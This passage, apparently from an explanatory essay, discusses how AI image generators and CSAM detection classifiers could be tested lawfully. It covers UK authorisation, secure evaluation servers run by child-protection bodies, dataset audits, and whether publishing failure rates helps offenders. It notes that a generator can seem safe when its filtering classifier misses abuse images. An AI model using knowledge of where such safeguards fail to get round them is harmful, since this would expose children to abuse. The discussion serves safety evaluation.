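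Authorised testing would still create abuse images, and a generator trained on pictures of real victims might reproduce them. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government promised strict safeguards and oversight. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes plans for a group to protect the data, prevent leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing. Testers could reduce the harm to themselves by having a classifier score each picture and then deleting it unseen. The result would then depend on the classifier, and a generator could seem safe because the classifier had missed abuse images.

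A British authorisation provides a defence only to British offences. Generating CSAM is illegal in the United States for any purpose (WebWire), so a company that ran the same test there would still be breaking the law. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses how far the two countries' laws on AI-generated images have diverged. An international company may therefore have to move its testing to Britain or leave it to a British organisation.

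### Secure evaluation servers

Child-protection organisations already hold confirmed abuse images lawfully. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, April 2026) suggests that organisations such as NCMEC or the IWF use these images for independent tests on closed evaluation servers. A developer would submit its detection software, the server would run it on a curated set of verified images, and the developer would receive only the results, including separate figures for different kinds of content and groups of people.

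NIST already tests age estimators in much the same way, on photographs that developers never see. A shared test set would also let people compare companies' figures, which they can't do now. François and Rao, who co-wrote the proposal, lead ROOST, which could benefit from wider testing of safety software, but the argument for comparable figures doesn't depend on whose software does best.

The proposal covers detection software, not generators. NCMEC or the IWF could use such a server to check a developer's claim about its output filter, but a good result wouldn't show what the generator can produce without the filter. An organisation with both a secure server and a British authorisation could run the generator itself there and release only the failure rate.

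An evaluation server cannot establish that a developer trained its generator without minors unless the developer also provides the training data. An auditor could then compare the whole dataset with lists of known abuse images and have people label a random sample. If a sample of 10,000 pictures contained no minors, up to 0.03% of the dataset could still show them, which would be 600,000 pictures in a dataset of 2 billion. The auditor would also need evidence, such as training records, that the developer used only this dataset.

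### Does publishing failure rates help offenders?

Offenders could use a published failure rate to choose a generator or filter. François and colleagues call this objection legitimate, but reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway and that secrecy mostly hides them from people who could address them. A company that knows its classifier does badly on certain images can send those to human reviewers or add another check. The researchers borrow the principle from computer security, where experts recommend several layers of protection rather than secrecy alone.

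The reply is convincing for overall error rates, such as those in OpenAI's recent classifier card. A detection rate of 85% helps a buyer judge how much more protection is needed without revealing to an offender which pictures will get through. The reply is less convincing for descriptions of the particular requests or alterations that defeat a safeguard.

Suriyakumar and colleagues published their error rates but withheld where the CSAM adapters came from and how they got access to them. They ask anyone who finds a weakness in the audit to report it privately, so that organisations using the audit can install a fix before the details become public. Private reporting works for software that its operator can update, but less well for an open-weight generator, because people who have already downloaded it can keep using the flawed version. Testers may therefore need to withhold the details of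 such a generator's failures permanently.
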